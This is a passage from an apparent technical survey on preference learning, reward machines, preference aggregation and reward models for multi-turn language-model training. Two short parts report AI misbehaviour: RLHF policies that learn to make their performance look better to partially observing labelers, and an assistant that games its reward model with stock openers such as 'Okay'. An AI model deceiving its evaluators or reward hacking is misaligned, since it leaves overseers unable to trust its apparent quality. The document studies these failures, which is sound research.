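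The theorem also requires the environment to forget. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from two different states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Once the bell has rung, it stays rung, and waiting doesn't ring it. If the agent waits, the rung and unrung states never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and the left side is at least 1. The guarantee therefore excludes permanent records of past events, which the bell task needs. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

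Labelers may also see only part of what happens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves that RLHF can then produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, or that spend effort on impressing the labeler. If the designer knows and models what the labelers can see, the labelers' choices sometimes determine the return function up to a constant. In other realistic cases, the return function stays ambiguous however many labels there are. Giving the reward model a longer memory wouldn't help with events that the labelers never saw.

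### Memory that people can read

The few discrete states of a reward machine are easier to inspect than an LSTM's memory, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns reward machines from comparisons. REMAP puts two histories in the same memory state as long as it has found no continuation after which their values differ. If the bell should ring exactly once, with no limit on the number of steps, a history without rings and one with two rings are both worth 0. One more ring makes the first worth 1 and leaves the second at 0, so they need separate states. The finished machine has three states, for no rings, one ring and more than one ring.

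When REMAP has a machine that fits all the answers so far, the teacher checks it and either accepts it or returns a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong value, along with the correct one. The number of checks is at most the number of memory states plus the number of possible values minus 1, which is four for the bell. The number of comparisons grows only polynomially. A less demanding version checks the machine on random test sequences instead. On 14 grid-world tasks with 100 runs each, the chance of finding exactly the right machine approached 1 as the number of test sequences grew.

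These guarantees require that the teacher's answers never contradict each other and that the list of relevant events be known beforehand. The teacher must also give the correct value for a sequence the learner gets wrong, which a comparison can't provide. When the teacher compares two sequences, it compares their final outputs. For a reward machine, these are the last rewards rather than the sums, so the teacher's comparison differs from the one human labelers make when they watch two clips.

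Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes some of these demands but usually gives up something else. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) needs neither rewards nor a list of events, and it establishes which trajectories suffice to recover the machine, but it learns from information about a policy instead of from preferences. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human labeler with an automaton written in advance, and a reward model learns from the automaton's choices between trajectories. The resulting behavior is guaranteed to be near-optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward class is rich enough and the agent explores sufficiently. However, the designer must already know what the agent has to remember in order to write the automaton.

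With temporal logic, the designer writes a formula about the whole trajectory, and people's comparisons set the weights of its parts. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) applies this method to robot navigation and Formula 1 data. A trajectory that violates the formula scores below every trajectory that satisfies it, whatever the weights. This prevents careless comparisons from overriding safety rules, but comparisons also can't correct a mistake in the formula.

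Such scores have expressive limits of their own, which Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) examine in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. One example uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", with the score min(w₁x, w₂y), to rank four trajectories with (x, y) values of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and no ratio puts both extreme trajectories above both middle ones. Six of the 24 possible rankings are achievable. The paper lists seven, but two of those would each require the ratio to be both above and below 1, and the list omits one achievable ranking. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 achievable, although the logical meaning is unchanged. Joining the copy with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. A designer's choice between logically equivalent formulas can therefore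 rule out some preferences.

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn an automaton with ranked states instead of a numerical score. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. Its owner most prefers that it start with the tulips and then pollinate another kind of flower, and least prefers that it pollinate nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Labelers may answer that they prefer one sequence, that they are indifferent, or that the two are incomparable. The bee's owner, for example, can't compare pollinating only tulips with pollinating two kinds of flowers starting with daisies or orchids. A numerical reward couldn't represent that answer even if the state included memory. The method recovers the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons include a particular set of informative ones. However, it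 assumes answers without errors, and deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the data is NP-complete in general.

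## Preferences that no single score can represent

Even a reward model with unlimited memory gives each trajectory one number, so it ranks all trajectories in a single order. Preference labels may not fit any single order, most obviously when they come from several people who want different things.

### One score for many labelers

Suppose a household robot can take route A, B or C. From best to worst, 60% of the labelers rank the routes A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The labelers make no mistakes, each pair of routes is compared equally often, and the designer pools the labels without recording who gave them.

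| Route | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other routes, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that the fit ranks options by their average win rate when the designer samples pairs uniformly and has unlimited labels. Up to scaling, this average is the Borda count, an old voting rule.

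The Borda count rewards dishonest voting. If the 60% falsely rank C above B, B's average win rate drops to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins.

B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but that depends on how much each group cares, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice service that asks students whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of students, lowering their utility by 1 unit, and raises the utility of the other 20% by 10 units. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels are against showing it. If it raised the minority's utility by only 2 units, showing it would lower average utility by 0.4 units, and the labels would be the same. So no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average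 utility from pooled comparisons like these.

They also find that pooling is harmless when people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every option. The fit then ranks options by average utility. The grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about other content.

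Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. A forgotten ring of the bell and the labeler's identity are both hidden context. Adding the labeler's identity to the input would let the model fit both groups' rankings perfectly, but the robot would still have to take one route. Their method fits a distribution of scores to each option instead of a single score. A designer can use a wide distribution to identify an option that labelers probably disagree about, but not to decide whose view should prevail.

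### People who discount the future differently

A designer who knows how much each person cares could compromise between them by taking a weighted sum of their values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this sum may not correspond to any Markov reward, even if each person's own reward is Markov.

Pitis's numerical example concerns one person torn between work and play, but it works equally well for a couple who share a robot. Each day, the robot either cooks a special dinner, worth 0.5 to Alice, or repairs the house, worth 0.3 to Bob. Alice discounts by a factor of 0.5 per day and Bob by 0.9. With equal weights, the plans have these values on the first day:

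| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always dinner | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| always repairs | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| one dinner, then repairs | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| two dinners, then repairs | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to cook dinner once and then do repairs forever. But the second day looks the same as the first, so a robot that still weighs the two people equally will cook again. It ends up cooking every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

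A Markov reward needs a single discount factor, but Alice and Bob may discount differently. Suppose two plans start with the same action, and their values from tomorrow on differ by Δ₁ for Alice and Δ₂ for Bob. If Alice and Bob have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the weighted difference today is w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂. A Markov reward with the same weights every day and a discount factor γ would make it γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). If Alice is indifferent between the plans and Bob is not, then Δ₁ = 0 and γ must equal γ₂. Reversing their roles requires γ = γ₁, so both conditions can hold only if Alice and Bob discount equally.

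Pitis's solution is to multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so a dinner counts for 0.25 and a repair for 0.27, and the robot switches permanently to repairs. This adds only one number per person to the state.

Memory therefore allows the reward to express the compromise, but it also ties every later decision to the plan made on the first day. After ten days, Alice's weight is about 0.001 and Bob's is 0.35, although Alice wants that evening's dinner as much as she wanted the first one. Pitis sees this as a strong argument against following the original plan forever, and proposes gradually returning the weights toward their starting values. The robot then follows its first plan less consistently, but takes later wishes into account.

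### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three equally large groups of labelers rank three routes from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the labelers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A score u that followed the majority would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Letting the reward depend on history doesn't help, because the three options could already be complete trajectories.

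One person can produce the same cycle by choosing whichever option is better on two out of three features. Kenneth May observed this in 1954, and *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) cites his observation. If the features are a robot's position, speed and stability, and ordering three ways of walking by each feature gives a different one of the three orders above, the features play the same role as the three groups of voters.

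Cycles matter most when they include the best options. If one route beats all the others, it can still be chosen despite a cycle among the rest. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge answers to 100 prompts. With enough answers per prompt, its judgments often formed cycles, and often no answer beat all the others. Asking about each criterion separately made both outcomes less common but did not eliminate either.

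### Several rewards with minimum levels

One response is to use several Markov rewards and require a minimum return for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy feasible if it meets every minimum. For the bell agent with a clock but no memory, two rewards are enough. One gives +1 per ring and requires a return of at least 1, and the other gives −1 per ring and requires at least −1:

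| Behavior | Return 1 (at least 1) | Return 2 (at least −1) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ring, at either step | 1 | −1 | yes |
| no ring | 0 | 0 | no |
| two rings | 2 | −2 | no |

Miura proves that this approach works for any division of deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable, as long as no acceptable policy has the same expected visit counts as an unacceptable one. Each minimum cuts the space of visit counts with a flat boundary and keeps one side. A deterministic policy's visit counts are a corner of that space, so a cut can always remove that corner without removing the others.

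The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that randomize. A bell agent that tosses a coin at each step rings once on average, so its returns are 1 and −1 and it meets both minimums, but it rings exactly once in only half of its runs. Different rewards would not help. The agent's visit counts are exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable behaviors, so it meets any minimum that both of them meet.

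Miura's construction can also require an unmanageable number of rewards, up to one per unacceptable policy, which could mean about a trillion on a grid with 20 cells and four moves. Far fewer often suffice, but Miura gives no algorithm for checking the conditions or finding a small set. The method separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank policies within either group. Miura leaves learning such rewards from comparisons to future work.

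### Policies that no other policy beats

Another response is to give up scoring individual trajectories and model the probability P(τ ≻ τ′) that a labeler prefers one trajectory to another. The designer then looks for the policy π with the best worst-case win rate:

max over π, min over π′ of E[P(τ ≻ τ′)],

where τ comes from π and τ′ from its opponent π′. An opponent can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than ½. Munos and colleagues note that John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to this game. It implies that some policy does guarantee ½, if policies may randomize. Such a policy is a von Neumann winner.

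For the three groups of voters, suppose the robot takes the routes with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are

- a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 against an opponent that always takes A,
- 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3 against one that always takes B,
- a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2 against one that always takes C.

These rates always add up to 3/2, so the lowest can reach ½ only if all three equal ½. That requires a = b = c = ⅓, as in rock-paper-scissors.

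The answer is less obvious when the majorities differ in size. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The average win rates of A, B and C are 65%, 35% and 50%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data in which each pair is compared equally often gives A the highest score. But an agent that always takes A loses to C 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner takes A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3, so it wins exactly half the time against every route.

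In the earlier example with a 60% majority for A, the von Neumann winner always chooses A, although 40% of labelers rank it last. The game, like the Borda count, does not account for how much people care. The game can also give worse results than a scalar reward when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 34, but it loses about 60% of comparisons with the sure reward, so the von Neumann winner chooses the sure reward.

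Wang, Liu and Jin's *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* shows how to find such a policy with existing learning methods. Two players each act in a separate copy of the environment and see only their own copy. The copies are connected only through the labeler, who compares the two resulting trajectories. Each player's policy in an equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner.

If preferences depend only on final states, each player can run a standard algorithm for environments whose rewards an adversary may change between episodes. After each episode, the player whose final state the labeler prefers receives 1 and the other 0. With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes at most about S²AH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of a von Neumann winner, ignoring logarithmic factors. If preferences depend on whole trajectories, one can adapt a more general algorithm that keeps every model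 compatible with the data, but the designer must specify in advance a class of functions that contains the true preferences.

The game is harder when there are several criteria. Suppose A always beats B on speed, B always beats A on safety, and an opponent may choose both its policy and the criterion. The agent's best strategy is to toss a coin between A and B, which guarantees a win rate of only ¼. If the opponent had to commit to a policy first, the agent could copy it and get ½ on both criteria. Zhang and colleagues point out that the minimax theorem fails here because the order of moves matters, so methods that train a policy against itself lose their usual guarantee. They solve this by limiting how far the opponent may depart from a reference policy.

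Similar penalties are common in games with a single criterion. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and later work penalize both players for departing from the reference policy, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same game for diffusion models.

### Cycles in long tasks

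Most of these methods assume a short, fixed number of steps. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, study tasks such as conversations and collect a comparison at every step, which takes more judging than comparing only at the end. Each player tries to maximize the sum of its win rates over all steps. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε policy updates to come within ε of an equilibrium, while earlier algorithms needed on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

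In 2026, Colaço Carr and colleagues went further by allowing tasks that never end. In their Markov decision contest, the labeler compares single steps, each consisting of a state and an action. The margin M is the probability that the labeler prefers one step to another, minus ½. They compare two policies by averaging the margin over pairs of steps, one drawn at random from each policy's long-run behavior. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero.

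Some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomize, and a linear program can find one in polynomial time. Treating each deterministic policy as a separate move in the game would require about a trillion moves on the grid with 20 cells and four actions. Describing policies by how often they take each action in each state reduces the problem to a linear program with 101 variables and 181 constraints.

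Hedged Policy Iteration is an algorithm proposed for larger tasks. In each round, it scores every step by its average margin against the current policy's steps, then makes actions with higher long-run total scores more likely. The score within a round is an ordinary Markov reward, but it changes whenever the policy does. When preferences form a cycle, taking one step too often makes the step that beats it more attractive. The algorithm returns a policy whose visit frequencies are the average over all rounds, and this policy's distance from optimal shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds.

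Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long. In 12 tasks, it learned more efficiently than an earlier self-play method or the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. Including the overlaps makes that count weaker evidence of an advantage. In 11 tasks, the preferences were differences in an ordinary reward, and only two tasks had cyclic preferences. A program supplied the preferences in all 13 tasks.

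Comparing single steps also doesn't remove the need for memory, because the state still has to record whether the agent has rung the bell. Suppose the bell agent with a clock repeats its two-step task forever. The wanted behaviors, "ring, wait" and "wait, ring", together contain the same steps as the unwanted ones, "ring, ring" and "wait, wait". If each wanted behavior beat each unwanted one, the four margins would have a positive sum. But that sum compares a collection of steps with itself, so it must be zero. The theory also excludes environments with traps, such as a cellar door that locks behind the robot, because it requires each policy to end up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts.

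### Optimal policies without a reward function

Some preferences have no cycles and still cannot be written as a reward. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, ask when such preferences have an optimal policy. They consider preferences between probability distributions over trajectories of a fixed length. They keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness and transitivity, drop continuity, and replace independence with a weaker condition called consistency. Under consistency, if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion, though a strict preference may become a tie.

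Suppose a designer refuses any plan with a chance of the robot falling down the stairs. The designer ranks safe plans by expected reward and puts all other plans below them, ordered only by the probability of a fall. Two safe plans of different quality become equally bad when each is mixed with a 50% chance of a fall, which violates independence but not consistency. The ranking also violates continuity, because any chance of a fall, however small, puts a good plan below a mediocre safe one. No reward function can express this ranking, even if the reward depends on the whole history. An optimal policy still exists, and it can be deterministic.

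The proof works backward from the last step. After each history, the agent picks the action that leads to the best distribution, given what it will do later. Consistency ensures that improving one branch of the future never makes the whole plan worse. Without it, the best plan at the start may require a later action that the agent should reject when the time comes. Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example of complete and transitive preferences for which no policy is optimal after every history.

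The theorem gives conditions under which a score exists, but not a way to learn it. Comparisons of finished clips don't show how a labeler ranks probabilities, and the optimal policy may depend on the whole history. A policy with limited memory can be optimal only if all histories that it can't distinguish at a given step share an optimal action. The bell agent without memory doesn't meet this condition at step 2. The theorem also doesn't cover cyclic majorities, which violate transitivity, or the preference that the cleaning robot toss a coin between kitchen and bathroom, which violates consistency.

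### The case for a single score

The strongest argument for a single score is that majority cycles come from counting votes, which a designer doesn't have to do. Suppose the three groups value routes A, B and C at (10, 9, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (1, 0, 3). The majorities still form a cycle, but the totals are 11, 12 and 5, so B is best. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up values, at least if the group's preferences should obey the same axioms as an individual's. On this view, a cycle shows that the labels omit how strongly people prefer one route to another, and a single score can still represent the goal.

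A single score is also easier to learn. For 1,000 options, a reward model has to determine 999 differences in score, while an unrestricted preference model has to determine 499,500 probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that if choices come from a reward, learning from comparisons takes no more episodes than learning from the reward itself. Their method queries a labeler only when the reward functions that still fit the data score a trajectory differently, so the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of training. With comparisons of single steps, it needs at most about SAH³/ε² episodes. Their bound for general preferences over final states is S times larger.

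The argument is weaker when comparisons are the only data, because pooled comparisons cannot in general recover the totals. Numerical ratings could, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to them by least squares recovers the average utility, even with hidden context. But they warn that this can be dangerous too, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. It also gives everyone else a reason to exaggerate.

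## Reward models for language models

The most common use of preference learning today is training chat assistants. A labeler reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that assigns a single score, r(x, y), to the whole text of prompt x and reply y. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the difference between the two replies' scores. This procedure does not add up rewards for separate steps, so it is not obvious that the limits of per-step rewards matter here.

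### A reply as a single action

If a whole reply counts as one action and the episode ends there, the reward model can assign each reply to a prompt its own score, so it can express any ranking of the replies that has no cycles. For example, it can express "State the warning exactly once" by assigning 1 to replies that state the warning once and 0 to all others, because its input is the entire reply.

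Some goals still can't be expressed because they concern more than one reply. For example, a designer may want the suggestions to vary when thousands of people ask for a baby name. No reward that scores replies one at a time can rank a varied mixture of names above every name in it, for the same reason that no reward makes the cleaning robot toss a coin.

The difference between partial return and regret disappears in this setting, because both replies are complete episodes with the same start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore expect their work on preference models to matter mainly for language models that make longer sequences of decisions.

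Preference labels determine a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which reply scores highest, so the constant matters only if scores from different prompts are added together.

### When the conversation continues

Conversations often continue after an assistant's reply, but labelers usually compare two replies to the same conversation so far, and training treats each reply as a complete task. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a discount factor of zero, because the assistant learns to maximize the score of its next reply and ignore everything after it. They say the work behind ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow makes this choice without explaining it. Nobody can tell from the labels that the choice is wrong, because the partial return of a single reply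 equals its immediate reward at any discount factor.

Suppose a user asks a vague question. An immediate answer solves the problem 40% of the time. Asking for details takes a little of the user's time, which counts as −0.1, but the next answer succeeds 90% of the time. A solved problem is worth 1, and the conversation ends after an answer.

| Reply | Immediate reward | Expected total | Optimal advantage |
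|---|---|---|---|
| answer at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| ask for details | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Labelers who judge by immediate reward choose the answer 62% of the time, so the assistant learns never to ask. If they judge by regret instead, they choose the question 60% of the time, and the same training code produces an assistant that asks. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest reading the fitted score as an optimal advantage. Under this reading, a discount factor of zero does no harm, because the reply with the highest advantage is also the best one in the long run.

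This reading requires labelers who look ahead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of example to argue that this is very hard, because a labeler can't easily tell whether a question was better than an answer without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. Knox and colleagues base their reading on how well regret explains choices in tasks such as the delivery grid, where the clips show simple moves on a visible map, but someone judging a chat has no such map.

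A designer can also deliberately include future rewards in the score. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, deploy an assistant, log its conversations and fit a model that predicts the total reward following each reply. They use this model as the reward model for ordinary single-reply training, then deploy the new assistant and repeat. In the example, the model would learn the expected totals of 0.4 and 0.8. They prove that the new assistant is at least as good as the old one over whole conversations if the predictions are exact and its replies have at least as high a predicted total as the old one's after every possible history.

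These predictions apply to the assistant that produced the logs, not to an optimal one. If the current assistant makes poor use of the details and succeeds only 30% of the time after asking, a question is worth 0.2 and the first round of training favors answering at once. Later rounds can correct this only if the logs still contain some questions. To address this problem, Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied replies, for example by prompting the assistant to change their tone or length. On six negotiation tasks between language models, their method did better than the single-turn and multi-turn baselines. It learned from negotiation outcomes, so the experiment does not show whether human comparisons contain the same information.

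### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, fits the language model itself to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximize the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a reference model π_ref. The policy that does this best is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

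where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves the score S = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which goes into the same loss as in contrastive preference learning. With β = 1, a policy that doubles the reference probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one predicts the choice with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

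This derivation treats the reply as one action, but a language model writes it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so S is a sum with one term per token:

S = Σ β log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)].

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, interpret these terms by treating text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each term then equals r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the token's optimal advantage under some token-level reward, with the penalty included in the values. Direct preference optimization is therefore related to contrastive preference learning, which also fits advantages through a policy.

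Regret produces fewer orderings of segments than partial return does, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that sums of advantages can still reproduce the choice probabilities from any token-level reward, provided that both replies are complete and start from the same prompt. The values at the start then cancel, and the values at the end are zero.

Adding up token scores does not limit which judgments a reward can express either, because the text so far records the entire history. A designer can give zero to every token except the last and use that token's reward to score the whole text. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) formally assumes that a reply's score splits into a combination of token rewards, and a suitable split always exists when the state is the full text.

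The warning that should appear exactly once shows how this works. Suppose a reply has two sentences, each of which may contain the warning, and treat each sentence as one token. The reference model includes the warning in each sentence half the time. Replies with exactly one warning score 1, others score 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy then has these terms:

| Reply | First sentence | Second sentence | Sum |
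|---|---|---|---|
| one warning | 0 | +0.38 | 0.38 |
| no warning or two | 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The sums differ by 1, as they should. A warning in the second sentence receives a reward of 0.38 if the first sentence had no warning and −0.62 if it had one. The bell agent's reward could not vary in this way. The first sentence receives a reward of 0 because both outcomes remain equally likely after it.

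Rafailov and colleagues also examined the token scores of a model trained on comparisons of summaries. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The scores changed mainly at these two errors. This suggests that judgments of whole replies can teach a model which words matter, though it is only an illustration. The scores also had flaws. Searching for summaries with a higher total probability helped at first, but wider searches produced longer and worse summaries.

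The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes applying the same loss to a whole dialogue as the straightforward extension. But the token derivation assumes that the model's choice of token determines the next state, and the user's next message is uncertain, so the values no longer cancel exactly. The sum of the assistant's terms then equals the total reward minus a constant and minus luck, which is how much better or worse than expected the user's messages turned out. If labelers judge results, they may prefer a lucky guess to a sensible question that happened to get a useless response, and training with this loss then makes the assistant less likely to ask. If they judge decisions, as the regret model assumes, the sum is the right quantity.

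### Scores for reasoning steps and turns

A single score for a long text gives little information about which part was good. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that assigning credit becomes harder as interactions get longer, which is why many methods derive signals for intermediate steps. In mathematics, process reward models score each step of a solution, which can require a lot of labeling. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 800,000 human labels.

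Adding up step scores can rank solutions incorrectly even if every label is right. Suppose a correct step earns 1 and a wrong step earns −1. A ten-step solution with one fatal error totals 8, while a correct five-step solution totals 5. A model that sees all the earlier steps could fix this by scoring the error at −10, but labels that only mark each step as right or wrong don't train it to do so. The sum also rewards padding a solution with trivial steps.

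Wang and colleagues infer the score of each turn from the outcome of the conversation, so the turns don't need labels. They give each token a term of the same form as in direct preference optimization, add up the terms over the conversation, and fit the logistic function of the total to an outcome between 0 and 1. A turn's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens. In a tutoring example, the scores of individual tokens kept fluctuating during training, but from about the 20th update the first response, which resolved an ambiguity in the student's question, consistently had the highest turn score.

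A second version divides the outcome among the turns in proportion to exp(score/η). With η = 1, an outcome of 0.8 and turn scores of 2, 1 and 0, the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A small η gives nearly all the credit to the highest-scoring turn, and a large η divides it almost equally. The shares always add up to the outcome, so a conversation with a bad outcome cannot receive a high total.

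Two of the three training algorithms that Wang and colleagues use compare a turn's reward only with rewards for the same turn in other conversations. These algorithms ignore the rewards of later turns, which again amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is reasonable if the turn scores already reflect what happens later in the conversation, and Wang and colleagues interpret the scores as advantages. They report better results than with the usual outcome-based rewards in tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, all with simulated users.

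### Two good replies that do not fit together

A reward model that scores each turn without seeing the others has all the limits of a per-step reward. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to a wedding and then writes, "Now book the hotel." Arriving on Friday or Saturday is equally good, but the hotel dates have to match the flight, which the model can't check from the hotel turn alone.

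| Flight | Hotel from | Each reply alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Friday | good, good | good |
| Saturday | Saturday | good, good | good |
| Friday | Saturday | good, good | a night without a room |
| Saturday | Friday | good, good | a paid night unused |

If the reward model receives only the latest request and the reply to it, the hotel replies have fixed scores h_Fri and h_Sat. The matching booking scores higher after a Friday flight only if h_Fri > h_Sat, and after a Saturday flight only if h_Sat > h_Fri. No scores satisfy both conditions, just as no per-step reward expressed "ring the bell exactly once". A model that receives the whole conversation can give +1 to a matching booking and −1 to a mismatch. The conversation text still leaves out some things that affect feedback, such as the reader's changing confidence, which Kausik and colleagues include in their model.

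Even when a reward model takes the whole conversation as input, comparing replies one turn at a time can fail to determine the conversation's total reward. Suppose the Friday flight is cheaper, but the hotel has no room on Friday. Labelers who see only the flights prefer Friday, so choosing Friday scores +1 and choosing Saturday scores −1. After the Friday flight, labelers prefer an honest reply that there is no room (+1) to a false confirmation (−1). After the Saturday flight, they prefer a correct booking (+1) to an incorrect one (−1). The best Friday conversation totals 2 and the best Saturday conversation totals 0, so maximizing the sum leaves the traveler without a room.

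The scores reproduce the labels on every turn, but the labels don't determine the constant added to all the scores after a given history. Subtracting 3 from the scores of both hotel replies after the Friday flight would change none of the predictions, but it would reduce the Friday total to −1. The constant doesn't matter when choosing a single reply, but it matters here because the first reply determines which history comes next. Labelers could show which total should be higher by comparing the two complete conversations, or by comparing the flights when they already knew about the hotel.

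A reward model may also fail to make good use of the context it is given. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the reward for a conversation was the mean of these scores. In single-turn training, the assistant had learned to begin many replies with "Okay", among other tricks that raised its score. A reward model that takes the conversation as input can penalize such repetition, but this one had not learned to do so, and the assistant exploited the same patterns in multi-turn training.

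### Whole conversations against single turns

Shani and colleagues tested whether comparing whole conversations helps. They trained language models to play a teacher, with another model as the student and Google's Gemini Ultra in place of human labelers. One version learned from comparisons of whole conversations, and another from comparisons of single replies, with Gemini Ultra instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. When Gemini Ultra compared the resulting conversations, it preferred the first version's 82% of the time for models with 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time for models with 770 million.

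Shani and colleagues also tried a single-turn version that continued the conversation from each reply before comparing the results. The continuations should provide the foresight that the advantage reading requires. In comparisons judged by a smaller model, this version did no better than asking for a prediction, and it lost to the version trained on whole conversations 59% of the time. They point out that such estimates become biased as training changes the assistant, because the continuations come from the old policy.

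Most public data sets would not support the whole-conversation approach. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that these data sets contain mostly single-turn pairs or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn. The researchers added 31,000 synthetic pairs to about 73,000 existing ones. For each synthetic pair, a language model continued the same conversation twice for up to five turns. In the rejected version, each reply answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked.

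The reward model trained on the larger set picked replies that led to better three-turn conversations, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning (78.6% to 82.5%). But Gemini 1.5 Pro also generated the synthetic pairs, so the judge and the training data may share biases. The rejected conversations also contain a bad reply on every turn, so a model that scored each turn alone could recognize them. The experiment therefore supports training on more varied conversations, but it doesn't show that the model learned how replies fit together.

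In *InterMT*, by contrast, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on single turns captured human preferences better than those trained on complete conversations. They collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. The result does not contradict the hotel example, because the single-turn models could see the earlier turns. Comparisons of complete conversations may also take more data to learn from, because each provides only one label for many replies.

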